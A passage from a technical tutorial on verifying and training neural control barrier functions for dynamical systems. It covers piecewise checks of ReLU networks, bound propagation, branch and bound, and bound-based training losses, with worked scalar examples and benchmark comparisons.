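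The loss in this loop contained no reward. Retraining preserved docking and the speed limit because the certificate covers both, but any other behaviour the reward had encouraged could deteriorate.

### Checking a ReLU network one piece at a time

General solvers make poor use of the structure of ReLU networks, which are built from max(0, a). If B is a ReLU network, the states that give the same neurons positive inputs form a piece with flat sides, on which B is a linear function w·x + b. Within a piece, the gradient of B is the constant vector w, and the zero-level set is a flat patch. The solver then only has to check whether w·f(x, π(x)) is non-positive on the patch, where f is the velocity. If the closed loop is linear, this check is a linear program. Otherwise, the dynamics are the only nonlinear part of the problem.

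A network with 1,024 neurons has too many possible patterns to check them all, but only the pieces that the boundary crosses matter. To find these pieces, Zhang and colleagues (2023) divided the domain into boxes and used guaranteed bounds on B to discard every box that the boundary cannot cross. In each remaining box, they used bounds on the neurons to list the patterns that might occur, then used linear programs to remove those that no boundary state has. For the two-variable system on which dReal failed at 64 neurons, a network with 1,024 neurons in one hidden layer had 548 boundary pieces, and the whole check took 108 seconds.

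The number of pieces the boundary crosses rises quickly with more state variables. For a spacecraft with six state variables and a network with three layers of 32 neurons, the boundary crossed 207,405 pieces. The check took almost four hours, most of it spent finding the pieces.

### Where the pieces meet

At a state where two pieces meet, B has a kink and no gradient. Such states fill no volume, but a check that ignores them can accept an invalid barrier function, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. With the sign used here, the barrier function is B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, which a network with four neurons computes exactly, and the region is a diamond. The system is dx₁/dt = x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂, and the input u has no limit.

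A check of only the four sides would accept an unsafe region. On each side, some input makes B fall. But near the top corner at (0, 1), B falls on the right-hand side only if u is about −5 or less, and on the left-hand side only if u is about 5 or more. At the corner, x₂ grows at a rate of 5 whatever the input, so the state leaves the diamond.

Their exact condition therefore adds a test wherever boundary pieces meet. For at least one of those pieces, a permitted input must both keep B from increasing in that piece and move the state into it or along its edge. In the example, moving into the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0, but keeping B from increasing there requires u ≤ −5. The left-hand piece has the mirror-image conflict, so B correctly fails the test.

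These tests take a lot of computation because any group of pieces that share a point may need its own test. If ten pieces share a point, there are 1,023 possible groups.

A fixed controller removes this extra work. Ren and colleagues prove that for a closed loop whose velocity is locally Lipschitz, the region is forward invariant if and only if w·f ≤ 0 on the boundary patch of every piece that the boundary properly crosses. They assume that B is not zero over a whole piece, which serves the same purpose as Nagumo's gradient condition. The kinks need no separate test. In the diamond example, a controller that satisfied the condition on both sides of the top corner would have to jump from about −5 to about 5 there. A continuous controller can't jump, so it must violate the condition on one of the sides close to the corner, where the piecewise check finds the failure.

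This case matters most for joint training, where the controller is an explicit network. It is also the easier case to refute. Ren and colleagues first run an ordinary optimiser on each piece, and any state it finds with w·f > 0 is a real counterexample. They call dReal for the proof only if the optimiser finds none.

In tests on 24 barrier networks for systems with two to six state variables, the new method proved 17 valid and the other 7 invalid. The 2023 method proved only five, all for the system with two variables, and otherwise ended undecided or ran out of memory. The new method was faster in all but one case, by a factor of 27 for one network with four state variables. Its running time still grows quickly with network size. With six state variables, going from two layers of ten neurons to two layers of twelve multiplied the running time by 16.

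Checking the initial and unsafe sets also takes less computation once the boundary pieces are known. A connected initial set lies inside the region exactly when it doesn't touch the boundary and at least one of its states is inside. The solver therefore only needs to check whether the initial set touches any boundary piece and evaluate B at one initial state.

### Training for fewer pieces

If the work of checking grows with the number of boundary pieces, training can try to keep that number small. SEEV (Synthesis with Efficient Exact Verification) does this and also uses a faster search. It trains only a control barrier function for a run-time filter, not a controller network, so its checks include the tests where pieces meet.

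The loss has one term for unsafe and initial states and another for states where no permitted input satisfies the barrier condition. A third term, the regulariser, applies to samples where B is close to zero. It uses a steep sigmoid to represent each sample's pattern of active neurons as numbers between 0 and 1, so that gradients exist. It then clusters the samples and penalises differences between patterns within each cluster. This pushes nearby boundary states to share a pattern, so the boundary folds less often, while distant parts can still have different patterns.

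For the six-variable spacecraft, the regulariser reduced the number of boundary pieces as follows:

| Barrier network | No regulariser | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strength 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 |
| 2 layers of 16 neurons | verification timed out | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 |

For the two smaller networks, the certified region kept its full size, more than 98% of the safe set, even at strength 50. For the aircraft that avoids a tree trunk, one network went from 40 pieces to 13 but lost about 6% of its region, while the regions of the other three grew slightly.

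To verify a trained network, SEEV starts from an unsafe state and an initial state, and searches the line between them for a piece that contains a boundary state. It then follows the boundary from piece to piece. For each neuron, it solves a linear program to check whether the boundary within the current piece reaches the place where that neuron switches. If so, it adds the piece on the other side to the list. SEEV avoids the grid over the state space that made the 2023 method slow in high dimensions. If the boundary has separate parts, each needs its own starting point.

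SEEV runs easy tests before hard ones. If B falls without any input on every piece that meets at some point, that point is safe, and the exact nonlinear test is unnecessary. This settled most cases. For the spacecraft, with a network of four layers of eight neurons, the walk found 4,918 pieces. Verification took 60 seconds, 14 of them on places where pieces meet, compared with 299 seconds for the 2023 method. For a system with eight state variables, SEEV took 22 seconds, while the 2023 method had not finished after three hours.

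Those two systems are linear, however, so most of the work reduces to linear programs. The nonlinear systems in the experiments had only two or three state variables. The regulariser applies only to the barrier network, and in joint training a solver must also account for the folds of a ReLU controller inside each boundary piece.

### Why the loop may never end

The loop of training and checking can run forever even if valid barrier functions exist. For dx/dt = x − x³, every interval from −r to r with r greater than 1 has a valid barrier function B = x² − r². Suppose training starts with r = 0.9. The solver returns a state at the end of the interval, where the motion points outwards, and training increases r until that state is no longer a counterexample. If each repair closes half of the remaining distance to 1, r becomes 0.95, then 0.975, and so on. Every round removes a real counterexample,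 but r always stays below 1, so the solver never finds a proof.

Training larger networks can also get stuck at a non-zero loss, or undo earlier progress while fixing a violation at a new state. If the loop has not ended after many rounds, nobody can tell whether training has missed a valid pair or none exists for networks of that size.

Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, remove part of this uncertainty for discrete-time systems with a fixed controller. They first train a barrier network in the usual way and then adjust only its last layer, as the sampling method in *Training with Hard Constraints* does. For a constant γ, the motion condition is

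B(F(x)) ≤ γB(x) at every state in the domain,

where F is the closed-loop step from one state to the next. With the other layers frozen, each condition at any one state is again linear in the last layer's coefficients. The valid coefficients therefore form a convex set, which means that any average of two valid choices is also valid.

Besides adding a sample, a counterexample now gives an inequality that every valid choice of coefficients satisfies and the current choice violates. The inequality therefore rules out part of the space in which valid choices could lie. If the current choice is near the centre of the remaining space, each new inequality rules out a large share of it.

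The scalar system shows this with one coefficient. With time steps of 0.1, the system is F(x) = x + 0.1(x − x³), and we use γ = 0.9 and B = x² − c. The domain is |x| ≤ 2, the initial set is |x| ≤ 1 and the unsafe set is |x| > 1.5. Every c between about 1.13 and 2.25 is valid. If the search starts with the range from 0 to 8, it first tries the middle, c = 4. The verifier returns an unsafe state inside the region where B ≤ 0, say x = 1.6, which shows that c must be below 1.6² = 2.56. The search then tries the middle of the remaining range, c = 1.28, which passes.

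With more coefficients, the same argument bounds the number of rounds. A cut that passes through the centre of gravity of a convex set, or removes it, takes away at least 37% of the set's volume. Suppose there are 20 coefficients, each between −1 and 1, and the valid choices contain a cube with sides of 0.02. The cube fills one part in 10⁴⁰ of the starting space, so after about 200 cuts the remaining space would be smaller than the cube. No cut removes a valid choice, so the search must succeed before then. Chen and colleagues use the analytic centre instead, which is easier to compute, and prove that if valid barrier functions exist, their search finds one in finitely many steps. The search needs a verifier that always returns either a proof or a real counterexample, because a spurious counterexample could cut away valid choices.

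The resulting condition is stricter because it applies at every state in the domain, inside the region or not, and γ has to suit the system. With γ = 0, every state would have to enter the region in a single step. With γ above 1, B would have to fall without limit along any trajectory that starts strictly inside the region, so the trajectory would have to leave the domain and the interior could not contain an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues make the condition more flexible while keeping the problem convex by using several barrier functions at once, called a vector barrier function. In their experiments, this fine-tuning raised the success rate with two kinds of verifier, one based on mixed-integer programming and the other on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed output ranges layer by layer.

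The guarantee doesn't extend to joint training as a whole. If the controller can change too, the inequalities are no longer linear, and a cut could remove valid pairs of controller and barrier function. The frozen layers may also be unable to represent any valid barrier function, and then the search shrinks the space until it is too small to be worth continuing. An engineer can still use the method as a last stage, after training both networks together and freezing the controller once it behaves well. The search then covers only the barrier network's last layer. If it fails, the earlier layers or the controller need more training.

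## How does bound propagation check whole regions of states at once?

Bound propagation computes a range that is guaranteed to contain a network's output for every state in a region, or cell. To prove a barrier condition, a verifier covers the domain with cells and shows that the computed range has the right sign on each one. Bound propagation doesn't need to determine which neurons are active, so one pass over a cell takes little more work than a few evaluations of the network. But the computed range is usually wider than the true one, so a valid barrier function can fail the test until the verifier uses smaller cells.

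### Interval bounds

The simplest method starts with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. To find the largest possible sum, the verifier uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. It does the opposite to find the smallest. Activation functions such as max(0, y) and tanh never decrease, so applying them to both limits gives the limits for the next layer. The verifier repeats this for each layer up to the output.

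In the small network N(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1. Interval bounds therefore place N between −1 and 2, but its true range is 0 to 1. Reaching −1 would require x = −1 in the first neuron and x = 1 in the second, which interval bounds cannot exclude because they treat the neurons as if they varied independently.

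### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by enclosing the output between two linear functions of the state. At each neuron, it bounds the activation curve with one straight line above and another below. For max(0, y) with y between −1 and 1, the upper line is (y + 1)/2, which joins the curve's end points. The lower line can be a·y for any slope a between 0 and 1.

In the example, the first neuron always equals x + 1. Replacing the second with its upper line gives N ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never negative. Replacing it with its lower line gives N ≤ x + 1 − ax. With a = 1 this is N ≤ 1, so the bounds match the true range exactly. With a = 0 the upper bound would be 2, no better than the interval bound, so optimising the slopes can tighten the bounds.

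In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with one of its two lines, chosen by the sign of its weight. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and the verifier repeats the step until only the state variables remain. Li and colleagues compare the running time to that of an ordinary backward pass for gradients. To draw a neuron's lines, the verifier needs the range of the neuron's input, which it can find by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

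### Bounds on the gradient and on products

These bounds are nearly enough to check the discrete-time condition, which compares only values of B. In continuous time, the verifier also needs bounds on the gradient of B and on the product of that gradient with the velocity.

By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product of its weight matrices and the slopes of its activation functions. For the ReLU activation, max(0, y), the slope is 0 or 1, and if y can have either sign in the cell, the verifier must allow the whole range from 0 to 1. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines gradient bounds for ReLU networks with linear bounds on the dynamics. For tanh, the slope is the bell-shaped curve 1 − tanh²(y), and *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025)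 explains how to bound it above and below by lines. These bounds can be loose, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say limits scalability. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, they report that tighter gradient bounds raised verification success rates to as much as 100% on systems including a pendulum, the Dubins car and a planar quadrotor.

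McCormick relaxation bounds a product of two quantities whose ranges are known. Let p lie between p₁ and p₂, and q between q₁ and q₂. Then p − p₁ and q₂ − q are both non-negative, so their product is too. Multiplying it out and rearranging gives

pq ≤ q₂p + p₁q − p₁q₂.

The right-hand side contains no product of p and q, so inserting linear bounds for p and q gives a linear function of the state. The other three pairs of end points give one more upper bound and two lower bounds in the same way. The verifier must apply this step when it bounds the gradient, which involves multiplying the slopes of successive layers, and again when it multiplies the gradient by the velocity.

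### Branch and bound by hand

The scalar system dx/dt = x − x³, which is safe but unstable at zero, can be checked by hand. With B = x² − 1.21, the certified region should be the interval from −1.1 to 1.1. The verifier has to prove that the Lie derivative, 2x · (x − x³), is negative wherever B = 0.

On the cell [0.9, 1.3], interval bounds place B between −0.40 and 0.48, so the cell may contain a boundary state. The gradient 2x lies between 1.8 and 2.6. The upper bound on the velocity combines the largest x with the smallest x³, and the lower bound combines the smallest x with the largest x³, which gives a range from −1.297 to 0.571. The upper bound on the product of gradient and velocity is then 2.6 × 0.571 = 1.48, so the check is inconclusive for this cell.

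Branch and bound splits an inconclusive cell and tries again on each part:

| Cell | Range of B | Upper bound on dB/dt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1.3] | −0.40 to 0.48 | 1.48 | split at 1.1 |
| [1.1, 1.3] | 0 to 0.48 | −0.07 | proved negative |
| [0.9, 1.1] | −0.40 to 0 | 0.82 | split at 1.0 |
| [0.9, 1.0] | −0.40 to −0.21 | not needed | discarded, B is negative |
| [1.0, 1.1] | −0.21 to 0 | 0.22 | split at 1.05 |
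| [1.0, 1.05] | −0.21 to −0.11 | not needed | discarded, B is negative |
| [1.05, 1.1] | −0.11 to 0 | −0.12 | proved negative |

The Lie derivative is actually positive between 0.9 and 1.0, but B isn't zero there, so this doesn't violate the derivative condition. The mirror image of the table covers the negative side. B is negative throughout [−0.9, 0.9] and positive beyond 1.3, so the condition holds on the whole line.

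Linear bounds settle the first cell without any splitting. A first-order Taylor expansion of the velocity around x = 1.1 gives −0.231 − 2.63(x − 1.1) plus a remainder. The second derivative is −6x, which limits the remainder to between −0.156 and 0 on this cell. The velocity is therefore at most 2.662 − 2.63x, which is never above 0.295. With p = 2x and q the velocity, the McCormick inequality becomes

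dB/dt ≤ 0.295 · 2x + 1.8(2.662 − 2.63x) − 1.8 · 0.295 ≈ 4.26 − 4.14x.

This is negative for every x above 1.03. The line through the endpoints of x² gives B ≤ 2.2x − 2.38, which is negative for every x below 1.08. Every state in the cell has x above 1.03 or below 1.08, so the cell contains no counterexample.

The condition dB/dt ≤ −αB takes more work to verify here because the verifier can no longer discard cells where B is negative. With α = 1 the condition holds throughout the region, but near x = 0.87 the margin is only 0.085, so interval bounds prove it there only on cells no wider than about 0.02.

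### A verifier for control barrier functions

Vertovec and colleagues combine these steps in a verifier for control barrier functions with tanh and other activation functions. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers handled only ReLU networks, whose gradients are simpler. The new one checks dB/dt ≤ −αB for the best permitted input, with α = 1 in all the experiments. For each cell, it proceeds as follows:

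1. Compute linear bounds on B. If B is positive throughout the cell, the cell lies outside the certified region and needs no further check.
2. Compute linear bounds on the gradient, starting at the last layer and multiplying in one earlier layer at a time with a McCormick relaxation.
3. Replace the dynamics with a first-order Taylor expansion around the centre of the cell, plus guaranteed limits on the remainder.
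4. Combine the bounds into a linear condition that implies the barrier condition. If it holds on the whole cell, the cell is proved.
5. Otherwise, use the opposite bounds to look for a real violation. If there is none, split the cell and repeat.

The dynamics need not be smooth or available as a formula. A local Lipschitz constant also gives linear bounds, and if a neural network represents the dynamics, bound propagation computes the bounds. Bound propagation could also handle an explicit neural controller, although the experiments did not include one.

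The best input in step 4 is again at a corner of the permitted set. The 2D-Control benchmark has two inputs, each limited to between −0.5 and 0.5 and added directly to the rate of change of one state variable. If ∂B/∂x₁ lies between 0.4 and 1 on a cell, the best first input is −0.5 everywhere in the cell and lowers the Lie derivative by at least 0.2. If ∂B/∂x₁ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the best first input changes within the cell and ∂B/∂x₁ may be zero, so the verifier can't guarantee any reduction until it splits the cell.

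The cells are triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three and their equivalents in higher dimensions. Vertovec and colleagues prefer them to boxes because the barrier condition usually couples several state variables, which makes splits along single axes less effective. They split each inconclusive cell across its longest edge. A linear function over such a cell is largest at a corner, so finding its maximum in n dimensions takes only n + 1 evaluations.

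Step 5 is useful in a counterexample-guided loop because it never returns a spurious counterexample. For example, the candidate B = x² − 0.9 is invalid for the scalar system with α = 1. On the cell [0.92, 0.94], B is between −0.054 and −0.016, so every state lies inside the claimed region. Interval bounds give dB/dt ≥ 0.164, so dB/dt + B is at least 0.11, but the condition requires it to be at most zero. Every state in the cell is therefore a real counterexample that training can use.

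Vertovec and colleagues gave identical trained networks to their verifier and to dReal, the SMT solver with a tolerance:

| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Time | Cells | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 (exponential and sine terms) | 2 | 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 (a disc and an L-shaped obstacle) | 2 | 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 (aircraft avoiding an obstacle) | 3 | 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timed out |
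| Darboux (polynomial system) | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | not run |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not run |

The verifier proved all six networks valid and was over 300 times faster than dReal on the two that dReal could finish. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since the verifier bounds many cells at once on a graphics processor, here a modest consumer model. The comparison gives little indication of how the method would rank against the piecewise checks, which work for ReLU networks but cannot handle tanh.

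The cart-pole needed about three million cells and 36 minutes, although it used the same network size as the aircraft and has only one more state variable. Its safe set limits only the cart's position. The model's domain ends where the pole leans 30 degrees or a speed reaches its limit, but the benchmark does not treat these edges as unsafe. If the certified region reaches these edges, the proof covers a trajectory only until it leaves the domain.

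One formula in the paper's appendix needs correcting before reuse. For an interval that contains zero, it uses the tangent to tanh at the left end as the lower bound. On the interval from −0.1 to 1, this tangent reaches 0.99 at the right end, where tanh is 0.76, so it isn't a lower bound. A verifier that used the formula as printed could accept an invalid barrier function. The line joining the curve's end points would be a valid lower bound on that interval.

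### α,β-CROWN as a control verifier

α,β-CROWN is a general neural network verifier that also combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Li and colleagues show how to apply it to control systems without writing a new verifier for each kind of certificate. The user writes the controller, the dynamics and the certificate as one program in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The verifier turns the program into a graph of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and sines, each with its own linear bounds. For a continuous-time system, it extends the graph with the operations that compute the gradient of B and then bounds the extended graph in the usual way.

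The verifier accepts only boxes as input, but the barrier condition applies where B ≤ 0, a region whose shape depends on the network. Li and colleagues therefore choose a box that contains the whole region and check that every state in the box satisfies B > 0 or dB/dt + αB ≤ 0. When the controller and barrier are trained jointly, dB/dt already includes the controller's effect on the state's velocity. For a control barrier function, dB/dt is the lowest Lie derivative over the corners of the set of permitted inputs.

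In a typical run, the verifier first searches for a counterexample by taking many states in the box and moving each by gradient steps towards a violation, without leaving the box. If it finds none, it bounds the whole box once, which may complete the proof. Otherwise, it splits the box into cells, processing up to tens of thousands in parallel and continuing to search for counterexamples inside them. If time runs out before it finds a proof or a counterexample, the result is inconclusive.

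The verifier can split a cell along its longest side, but it often works better to split the side across which the computed linear bound changes most. Suppose the bound changes by 10 per unit along x₁ and by 1 per unit along x₂, on a cell 0.1 wide in x₁ and 0.5 wide in x₂. The bound then changes by 1 across x₁ and by 0.5 across x₂, so the verifier splits x₁ even though it is the shorter side.

Several extensions tighten the bounds further. The α in the name refers to optimising the slopes of the lines, such as the slope a in the small network above. The β refers to splitting on whether a neuron is active instead of on the state. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints already available during verification to trim parts of a cell that are proved or irrelevant. In the scalar example, the bound B ≤ 2.2x − 2.38 would trim [0.9, 1.3] to about [1.08, 1.3] before the next calculation.

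Users of dReal can also keep their existing scripts, since α,β-CROWN offers an interface with the same commands.

### Controller and dynamics bounded separately

A verifier that first bounds the controller's output and then passes that range to the dynamics ignores how the control input depends on the state. Suppose dx/dt = x + u, with the controller u = −2x, on the cell [1, 2]. The controller's output lies between −4 and −2, and from this range alone the verifier can conclude only that dx/dt lies between −3 and 0. For any barrier function of the form x² − c, the upper bound on the Lie derivative is then zero, which does not prove a strict decrease. Keeping u as a function of x gives dx/dt = −x, which lies between −2 and −1, so the Lie derivative is at most −2.

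The closed loop is often safe because the controller counteracts the system's own motion. Linear bounds preserve much of this cancellation because they express the controller's output in terms of the state. This is a good reason to put the controller, the dynamics and the barrier function B into one graph.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) makes the same change for reachability analysis. Its program, CLIPPER, encloses the dynamics in linear bounds and propagates these together with the controller's. On 12 standard problems in discrete time, CLIPPER produced results for ten. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN but analyses the network and the dynamics separately, did so for four. Another program that separates the two did so for seven, so other differences between the tools probably contributed. Separate bounds should also be a bigger problem in reachability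 analysis, where errors can accumulate from step to step. A barrier check concerns a single instant, so its error only has to be smaller than the margin of the condition.

Even with everything in one graph, the bounds depend on how the expression is written. In the scalar example, the cell [1.1, 1.3] passed because the verifier multiplied the gradient by the velocity. The same Lie derivative written as 2x² − 2x⁴ has an interval upper bound of 3.38 − 2.93 = 0.45 on that cell, which is inconclusive. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis*, found a similar effect when certifying contraction, a property that makes trajectories converge towards each other. An asymmetric form of the condition gave tighter bounds than the usual symmetric form.

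Tighter bounds can also take so long to compute that the time might be better spent splitting more cells. In one test, Akinwande and colleagues bounded each coupled term in a vehicle's dynamics, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, as a single function. Breaking the terms into elementary operations instead made the computed set of reachable states about a third as large, but took seven times as long.

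### What bound propagation gives up

Given enough time, an exact method for ReLU networks finds either a proof or a real counterexample. Bound propagation can also end without an answer, when the bounds are too loose to decide and the verifier keeps splitting until its budget runs out. The engineer then doesn't know whether B is invalid or whether a few more splits would have completed the proof.

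As with dReal, splitting can never decide a cell that contains a boundary state where the Lie derivative is exactly zero, as happens on the hand-made lane ellipse. An exact method can apply Nagumo's non-strict condition at such a state, but bound propagation needs the condition to hold with a margin, which training has to provide.

The gradient bounds for a ReLU barrier network can also stay loose around a kink, however small the cell is. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its gradient is 1 everywhere. But on any cell with zero in its interior, both neurons can switch, so each slope is bounded only between 0 and 1. The computed gradient bounds are therefore 0 and 2, and shrinking the cell around zero doesn't tighten them. The verifier has to split on the neurons instead and treat x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, the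 gradient bounds tighten as the cells shrink.

In return, the verifier can handle larger networks and more kinds of functions. Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with two tools that encode the controller exactly as a mixed-integer program. These tools supported only four of the 12 problems, mostly because they require ReLU controllers, and CLIPPER was 3.5 to 1,000 times faster on all four. The exact piecewise check is better for small ReLU networks when the margin is also small, because it can settle cases that bound propagation would split indefinitely.

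## Can guaranteed bounds be used as the training loss?

Guaranteed bounds can replace samples in the loss, and training then ends with a proof rather than a candidate that may fail verification. In the counterexample-guided loop, the learner reduces violations at sampled states, while the verifier computes bounds over whole cells. The sampled loss doesn't train the networks to be easier to bound, so a controller and barrier function can satisfy every sample and still fail verification many times. A bound-based loss trains them on the same kind of bounds that the verifier computes.

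### From samples to cells

Write a safety condition as c(x) < 0. The sampled loss adds up max(0, c(s) + ε) over the samples s. The bound-based loss divides the domain into cells and computes, for each cell q, an upper bound U(q) that c cannot exceed anywhere in the cell. It then adds up max(0, U(q) + ε) over the cells. The proof takes two steps:

1. No term can be negative, so if the sum is zero, U(q) ≤ −ε for every cell.
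2. Every state x lies in some cell q, so c(x) ≤ U(q) ≤ −ε < 0.

Bound propagation computes U(q) from the network weights using sums, products and activation functions, so gradient descent can lower U(q) like any other loss.

For example, the system dx/dt = x + u has one state variable, x. Its controller is u = −kx, where the gain k is trainable, and the barrier function is B = x² − 1.21. Any k above 1 makes the region from −1.1 to 1.1 forward invariant. With k = 1.06, the Lie derivative at the boundary is −0.145, so a sampled loss with a tolerance of 0.01 is zero.

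Now suppose the loss uses interval bounds on the cell [1, 1.2] and bounds x and u separately. The velocity can then be as high as 1.2 − 1.06 = 0.14 and the gradient of B as high as 2.4, so the bound on the Lie derivative is 0.34. Gradient descent reduces it by raising k, and the loss reaches zero once k is slightly above 1.2. Splitting the cell into four lowers the bound to −0.02 or less on every piece, so k can stay at 1.06. Training with large cells therefore produces a controller that steers about 13% harder than it needs to, while small cells take more memory and time.

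### A verifier inside the training loop

In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) used a bound-propagation verifier inside the training loop but still computed the loss from samples. They trained a control barrier function for a run-time filter, not a controller network.

Their loss aims for the largest region that any controller could keep safe. With the sign convention used here, it penalizes violations of two conditions at each permitted state. B must be at least minus the distance to the edge of the permitted set, and the best permitted input must achieve dB/dt ≤ −γB for a positive constant γ. Apart from a small safety margin, the loss is zero only if both conditions hold and at least one holds with equality. Requiring equality keeps training from making B higher than necessary, which would shrink the region.

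After every 20 passes through the data, the verifier covers the state space with boxes and splits any that fail, until their half-width reaches 0.005. The centres of the boxes that still fail become new training data. Some of these points may be spurious counterexamples, especially because the verifier bounds B, its gradient and the velocity separately.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum with two state variables and a network of 36 neurons. After 200 passes over a fixed set of 100,000 states, the network still violated the derivative condition. With the verifier in the training loop, the network was verified after 240 passes, and the whole run took 20 minutes. Training with the same loss but an SMT solver as the verifier produced no proof after 100 rounds and 89 minutes.

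The two verifiers took about equally long per check (16 and 15 seconds), but the bounding verifier supplied roughly 4,000 new training states per check, one every 0.004 seconds on average, while the solver supplied roughly 11, one every 1.34 seconds. The comparison covers only one small system, and Wang and colleagues note that the method's time and memory grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

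### Set-based training of a barrier certificate

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* removes the separate verifier. It represents sets of states as zonotopes, shapes made of a centre and several line segments, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. A box is a simple example. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, and each nonlinear layer adds segments to cover the approximation error. The loss has three terms:

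- For the unsafe set: max(0, ε − the lower bound on B).
- For the initial set: max(0, the upper bound on B).
- For each zonotope in an enclosure of the zero-level set: max(0, the upper bound on dB/dt + ε).

If the sum is zero, all three barrier conditions hold, by the same two steps as above.

The last term is the hardest to compute, because the method has to enclose the zero-level set again after every weight update. It uses the fact that the output of the network depends on the same factors as the input state. On the lane ellipse B = y²/16 + θ² − 1, take the cell with y = 3 + 0.5a and θ = 0.6 + 0.2b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying out gives

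B = −0.050 + 0.188a + 0.24b + e,

where e collects the squared terms and lies between −0.028 and 0.028. B can be zero only if 0.188a + 0.24b lies between 0.022 and 0.078, which is a diagonal strip covering about 11% of the cell. The method discards the rest of the cell, splits what remains and repeats. The enclosure may contain states that are not on the boundary, but it never omits one that is.

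The researchers tested 13 systems with two to nine state variables, training from ten random sets of initial weights for each. Their method produced a valid certificate in every run. Fossil, the counterexample-guided program, succeeded in every run on ten systems and in 70%, 80% and 90% of runs on the other three. SynNBC, which also alternates training and verification, solved five systems. PRoTECT, which searches for polynomial certificates by sum-of-squares programming, solved six. Both SynNBC and PRoTECT handle only polynomial dynamics, which ruled out five of the systems.

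These success rates overstate the method's strength. For eight of the 13 systems, including every one with more than three state variables, the network was a single linear layer. B was then a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, so its zero-level set was flat. In one of these systems, x₁ is constant, x₂ grows, all initial states have x₂ ≥ 2.7 and all unsafe states have x₂ ≤ 2.3. B = 2.5 − x₂ is a valid certificate and is easy to find by hand. The results in high dimensions are therefore weak evidence of how the method performs on networks with hidden layers.

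The researchers also chose the network and the enclosure settings separately for each system. When they varied both on a linear system with four state variables, the flat function succeeded in every run. Networks with one hidden layer succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs, and those with two hidden layers in 30% to 50%. A system with an exponential term needed hidden layers, and the number of splits in the enclosure determined whether training succeeded.

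Set-based training was faster than Fossil on nine systems. On the linear system with eight state variables, it took 1.0 second and Fossil took 47.7. But it was slower on the system with the exponential term, where it took 19 seconds and Fossil took 0.1.

The method trains only B. Every system in the experiments is a fixed equation dx/dt = f(x) with no control input. An engineer could include a finished controller in f, but training would not change it.

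### Training a controller under random disturbance

*Training with Hard Constraints* includes the controller in the bound-based loss for systems driven by continuous random noise. The certificate V is the same as in the paper's sampling method. V guarantees that the system reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β, where β is the lowest value V may take on unsafe states.

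Suppose the system reaches the unsafe set before the goal with probability p. V is at least β on the unsafe set and never negative, so its average when the system first reaches either set is at least pβ. V falls on average until then, so this average can't exceed V's starting value, which is at most 1. Therefore p ≤ 1/β. V also can't keep falling on average forever, so the system must reach one of the two sets. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of reaching the goal first requires β = 20.

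The average rate of change of V has an extra term for the noise, which depends on the second derivatives of V. Take a system with dx/dt = −x plus noise of strength 0.2, and let V = 4x². The motion without noise contributes −8x². The noise contributes half of its squared strength times the second derivative of V, which is 0.5 × 0.04 × 8 = 0.16. V therefore falls on average only where |x| is above about 0.14, so the goal has to contain all states with smaller |x|. If the initial states have |x| ≤ 0.5 and the unsafe states have |x| ≥ 2.5, then V is at most 1 initially and at least 25 in the unsafe states, which guarantees success with probability at least 1 − 1/25 = 96%. The real probability is much closer to 1, because noise this weak almost never pushes the state out to 2.5.

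The loss has one term for each of the four conditions on V, summed over cells. The controller appears only in the term for the average rate of change, and the gradient of that term updates both networks. Each condition has its own set of cells, so the same region can be divided finely for one condition and coarsely for another.

Two rules limit the number of cells. At regular intervals, training ranks the cells by how far they violate a condition and splits only the worst ones, up to a fixed number. It also merges neighbouring cells that satisfy their condition by a wide margin. This margin needs tuning because if it is too small, the merged cells violate their condition and training loses progress, and if it is too large, few cells merge.

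The paper proves that if a network satisfies all the conditions strictly, its loss goes to zero as the cells shrink, provided the bounds also tighten. Using smaller cells can therefore overcome loose bounds for such a network, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find one.

All the results below guarantee a probability of at least 95%:

| System | State variables | Controller | Time | Cells |
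|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear drift with noise | 3 | given | 11 minutes | 7,319 |
| Linear drift with noise | 4 | given | 71 minutes | 61,228 |
| Linear drift with noise | 5 | given | 32 hours | 342,208 |
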